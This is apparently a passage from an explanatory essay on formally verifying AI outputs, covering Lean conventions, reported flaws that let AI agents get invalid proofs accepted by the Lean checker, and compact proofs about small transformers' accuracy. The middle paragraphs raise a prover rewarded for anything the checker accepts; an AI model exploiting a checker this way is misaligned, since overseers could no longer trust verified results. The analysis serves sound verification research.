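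Small conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be formally true but not what the author intended. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof because the statement is shorter, but a reader also has to check every definition it relies on.

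DeMillo and Lipton also question the reliability of the proof checker. They report that in the summer of 2026, adversarial tests and AI agents exposed flaws that let the checker Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker missed the errors too. Two checkers that each accept one false proof in 1,000 would both accept only one in a million if their mistakes were independent, but a shared flaw removes this advantage. A false theorem in a shared library would be especially serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

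These flaws prove that ε isn't zero, but they don't show that errors are common in ordinary verified proofs. The larger concern is a system that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded for anything the checker accepts. DeMillo and Lipton add that OpenAI withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors, but they don't say whether Lean had verified any of them. They also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which goes well beyond their evidence. Another objection is that an unreadable proof teaches mathematicians nothing. That may be right, but it concerns whether the proof is useful, not whether the theorem is true.

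Most factual claims don't have a formal proof. A program can check a birthday against the civil register, but this shows only that the two agree.

### Proofs about a trained network

We can try to prove something about a network's fixed weights instead of checking its outputs one at a time. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is impossible for larger inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

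A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an argument about how the network works. Suppose the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one is a sum of four contributions, one from each position in the list. We can find the lowest contribution from each position by checking 4 × 64 = 256 cases. If the four lowest contributions add up to a positive number, the right answer always scores higher than the wrong one. If they don't, the proof fails, although the network may still be right because the lowest contributions might never occur together.

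Gross and colleagues developed 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small, patternless errors in the weights. For example, if 100 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, the size of their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a sum as large as 1.

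Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and it ran about three times as fast as checking every input.

The guarantee is certain, unlike the result of a random test, but both tasks are small enough to check completely and have exact rules for the right answer. To prove that a language model states birthdays correctly, we would first need a complete and correct list of birthdays.
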